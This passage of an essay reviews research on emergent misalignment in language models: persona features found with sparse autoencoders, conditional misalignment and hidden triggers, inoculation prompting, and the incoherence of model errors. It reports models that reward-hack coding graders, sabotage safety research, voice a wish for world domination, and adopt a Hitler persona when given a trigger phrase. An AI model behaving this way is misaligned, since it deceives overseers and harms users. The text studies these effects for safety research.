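Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to find out what fine-tuning had changed inside GPT-4o. From the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, they kept the ten that had the greatest influence on misaligned answers. The most influential feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

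They suggest that fine-tuning strengthens such a character because the character makes the wrong answers in the training data more probable, which lowers the loss. It also brings other behaviour that was never in the data. In the selection picture, the character is a shared mechanism with a large immediate gain.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering one feature made previously well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This supports the idea that the characters came from pretraining, but it does not prove that the models learned the features from those stories.

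### Why the broad change may be easier to learn

Soligo and colleagues (2026) argue that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task. A small calculation shows how this could happen, even though "write insecure code" is a narrower instruction than "be malicious".

Let a model's tendency to give bad answers be s + c on prompts that involve code and s on all others. Fine-tuning on insecure code pushes s + c towards 1 but never tests s alone. If both parts start at zero and respond equally to training, they end at 0.5 each, so the model also has a tendency of 0.5 to give bad answers to ordinary questions. If the model already learned a villain character in pretraining, and this makes s respond four times as strongly as c, training ends at s = 0.8 and c = 0.2. The narrow solution, s = 0 and c = 1, would fit the data equally well, but the data don't favour it.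 Similarly, the toy maze agent's training data didn't distinguish the corner from the exit.

Suppose the training data also contain ordinary questions with good answers. The loss is lowest at s = 0 and c = 1, however few of these questions there are. Given enough training, the bad tendency disappears from answers to ordinary questions and reaches full strength on code.

Dubiński and colleagues found a similar pattern, which they call conditional misalignment. They trained models on insecure code mixed with helpful chat, then tested them on Betley's general questions. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% in GPT-4o and 2.1% in GPT-4.1. But when they instructed the models to write each answer as a Python string, the rates at the same mix rose to 25.0% and 43.3%.

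The cue that triggers misaligned answers doesn't have to involve code. GPT-4o was also trained on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned a fishing trip instead.

The calculation also suggests why the kind of good data matters. Chat data tests s alone, whereas secure code only lowers the target for s + c. Wang and colleagues mixed insecure code with secure code and saw mild misalignment on ordinary questions when 75% of the code was insecure. The two research groups used different graders, so the comparison is only a rough one.

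The calculation fails when the good data come after the insecure code. It predicts that chat training would remove the general tendency, s, and leave the code-specific one, c, untouched. Dubiński and colleagues trained the insecure-code version of GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of helpful chat. Afterwards, the Python instruction still raised the model's misalignment rate, but only to 0.41%. In the real network, the two tendencies evidently overlapped enough for chat training to weaken both.

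### Distance from the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) claim in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that one can predict, before fine-tuning starts, where the misalignment will appear. They ran the original model on the training prompts and averaged its activations. They then measured how far its activations on each of 822 test prompts were from that average. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data tended to get worse answers. The rank correlation averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would mean that a closer prompt always got a worse answer. Before fine-tuning, it was −0.07.

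These figures probably overstate somewhat how well the method works. Li and colleagues reported the correlation from the best layer and averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at similar distances, which smooths out differences between individual prompts. However, the correlation appeared across many layers.

They also changed the format of datasets while keeping the content, for instance by turning bad medical advice into code. This reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. In another test, they took a version of the open model Olmo trained on bad medical advice and removed the direction in its activations most closely linked to misalignment. Its rate of misaligned answers fell from 4.48% to 1.30%. In a version trained on insecure code, removing the direction raised the rate to 15.28%. Emergent misalignment therefore does not always depend on one shared direction.

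Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does not give the model a general evil persona. They compared fine-tuned models with the original models instructed to be evil, and found no consistent link in the instructed models between distance from the fine-tuning data and bad answers. But the instructed models had never trained on that data, so there was little reason to expect a link. Fine-tuning could also have taught the model to adopt a malicious character in contexts that resemble the training data. That would produce both the correlation in the fine-tuned models and the conditional misalignment that Dubiński found.

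Other results may depend on incidental features of the data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that 120 examples of secure code were enough to realign a misaligned GPT-4o almost completely. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found very fast recovery at first, but traced most of it to differences in response length. Once the lengths matched, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Quick recovery is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning simply switches a model from one character to another.

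### Cheating and how training presents it

Reinforcement learning can produce bad behaviour without a dataset of bad answers if the grader has loopholes. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied a version of Claude that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. According to Anthropic's *The persona selection model* (2026), it also sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. When the training prompts explicitly asked the model to cheat, the desire for world domination did not appear.

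The selection picture offers one explanation for this remedy. If the prompt asks for cheating, the model's existing habit of following instructions already produces the rewarded action. Strengthening a malicious character then adds less reward, just as a strong corner mechanism left little error for the exit mechanism to correct. Anthropic instead attributes the result to what cheating implies about the character, since someone who cheats on request need not be malicious. Both explanations predict that a request should help, so the result cannot decide between them.

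Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found weaker effects. A model trained to cheat on real coding problems gave no misaligned answers on their main test, but it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. The feature for morally questionable characters was also more active. The developers used different models, training tasks and tests, so it is unclear how much broad misalignment reward hacking usually causes.

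Asking for the bad behaviour in training, known as inoculation prompting, can also leave a trigger behind. Dubiński and colleagues used a dataset that mixed 90 answers matching details of Hitler's life, such as his favourite composer, with 3,000 harmless examples. Without inoculation, the trained GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the dataset's unusual format. When the researchers added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" in training, most of the models almost never did so. The rate rose to nearly 100% when the researchers supplied the instruction again.

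The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also triggered the Hitler persona at a substantial rate. "When roleplaying, be funny!" triggered it too, at rates that ranged from zero to 90% across training runs. The similar response to an instruction and its opposite is good evidence for a heuristic that responds to wording, since a system that planned around the meaning of its instructions should treat the two differently. The effect may be specific to this inoculation prompt, though, because when a different one was used, the only remaining triggers were those that closely resembled it.

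Most of these experiments trained the model on answers it had not written, whereas reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers. To get closer to this, Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 generate deliberately wrong trivia answers and then trained it on them with an inoculation prompt. When the prompt appeared again, 11.6% of its answers to the general questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Similar and opposite prompts no longer had any effect. The advantage of using a model's own answers was also clear in DeepSeek-V3.1, but not in Qwen3-32B.

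Removing cheating from the rewarded answers may not be enough either. Azarbal and colleagues (2025) found that training which rewarded only correct answers still reinforced reasoning related to hacks. The update rule can do this because it also makes thoughts about cheating more likely when they come before a rewarded honest answer, just as it can reinforce a needless detour on the way to a maze's exit. Alternatively, thinking about the tests may have helped the model find correct answers, and training favoured it for that reason.

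### Characters learned in pretraining

The persona selection model is a third account of what training does, alongside the patchwork and coherent planning. To predict text, a network must learn to imitate the people and fictional characters who appear in it. Anthropic calls these imitations personas and distinguishes them from the network that produces them. When someone talks to a chatbot, the network continues a dialogue between a user and a character called the Assistant. Later training makes this character more knowledgeable and helpful, but according to Anthropic, the character stays roughly within the range of personas the network learned in pretraining.

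This accounts well for the breadth of emergent misalignment. When training gives evidence that the Assistant cheats, related traits also become more likely, because those traits go together in human writing. It also accounts for Betley's control, where the requests were legitimate and so the same code implied nothing bad about its author. The experiment with Alice and Bob showed that reinforcement learning can select between two characters, but the researchers had put both into the model.

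The effects of format and wording are harder to explain. Bad medical advice implies much the same about its author whether it appears as chat or as code, yet Li and colleagues found that format made a large difference. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn conditional personas, with different characters for different cues. This fits their results but weakens the persona account, because if any cue can have its own character, "a set of conditional personas" and "a patchwork of heuristics" may describe the same network.

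The account also leaves open how the network produces a character's behaviour. A network could imitate a scheming character by repeating familiar phrases or by working out plans on the character's behalf. Its behaviour in a few conversations would look similar either way.

Anthropic is confident that persona selection is an important part of how current assistants behave, but unsure whether it is the whole explanation. Training after pretraining might give a network goals that do not belong to any persona. The account might also become less accurate as this later training grows longer, since the personas come from pretraining. Anthropic notes that developers greatly increased the scale of later training in 2025 and expects this to continue.

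### Systematic and inconsistent errors

All these studies look for a pattern in bad behaviour. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how much of a pattern there is when a model tries the same task many times. They divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. The study defines error-incoherence as variance divided by total error.

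Suppose a question has four options and A is right. One version of the measure, based on squared differences, writes each answer as a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. It gives these results:

| Answers over many attempts | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Each option 25% of the time | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |
| A 70%, B 30% | 0.18 | 0.42 | 70% |
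| A 70%, B, C and D 10% each | 0.12 | 0.48 | 80% |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included science questions, repairs to real software and multiple-choice questions about AI safety. On all of these tasks, errors were more incoherent on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

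Harder questions usually need more reasoning, so difficulty could explain this. To check, the researchers split the attempts at each question into those longer and shorter than the median. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but much more incoherent. Length therefore predicts incoherence even on the same question. Longer reasoning may not be the cause, though, because a model may write more after its reasoning goes off track. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly in all of them except Sonnet 4.

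Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions than smaller ones did. On the hardest questions, their errors were as incoherent as those of smaller models or more so, though this trend was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced the variance, as expected, but an agent acting in the world often can't undo a step and try again.

In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers to imitate an optimiser that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models came closer to the right target on average, but their variance fell more slowly than their bias. They conclude that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. This counts against the expectation that larger networks become coherent optimisers by default. However, the models learned by copying single correct steps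 and never practised recovering from their own mistakes, so training on whole attempts might have given a different result.

Hägele and colleagues infer that advanced systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. Their results are evidence against a stable mistaken aim on these tasks, but only indirect evidence for a patchwork of heuristics, because both heuristics and planners can produce consistent errors. Language models that add numbers by checking only one digit ahead for a carry make the same mistake every time. Leela, which contains a planner, systematically plays safer moves instead of some winning sacrifices.

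The measure can also make purposeful behaviour look random. In the third row of the table, the model makes the same mistake every time it fails, yet 70% of its error counts as incoherent. An agent that worked honestly in 70% of attempts and pursued one harmful plan in the other 30% would get the same score. To find such an agent, researchers would need to compare the failures and check whether they serve the same goal.

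The tasks had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe that the training objectives matched what people wanted. They divide bias into how far the model departs from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what the developers intended. Greater capability could reduce both the variance and the first kind of bias, but it would not correct a badly chosen objective. If the objective were badly chosen, the remaining errors would become more systematic as models improved.
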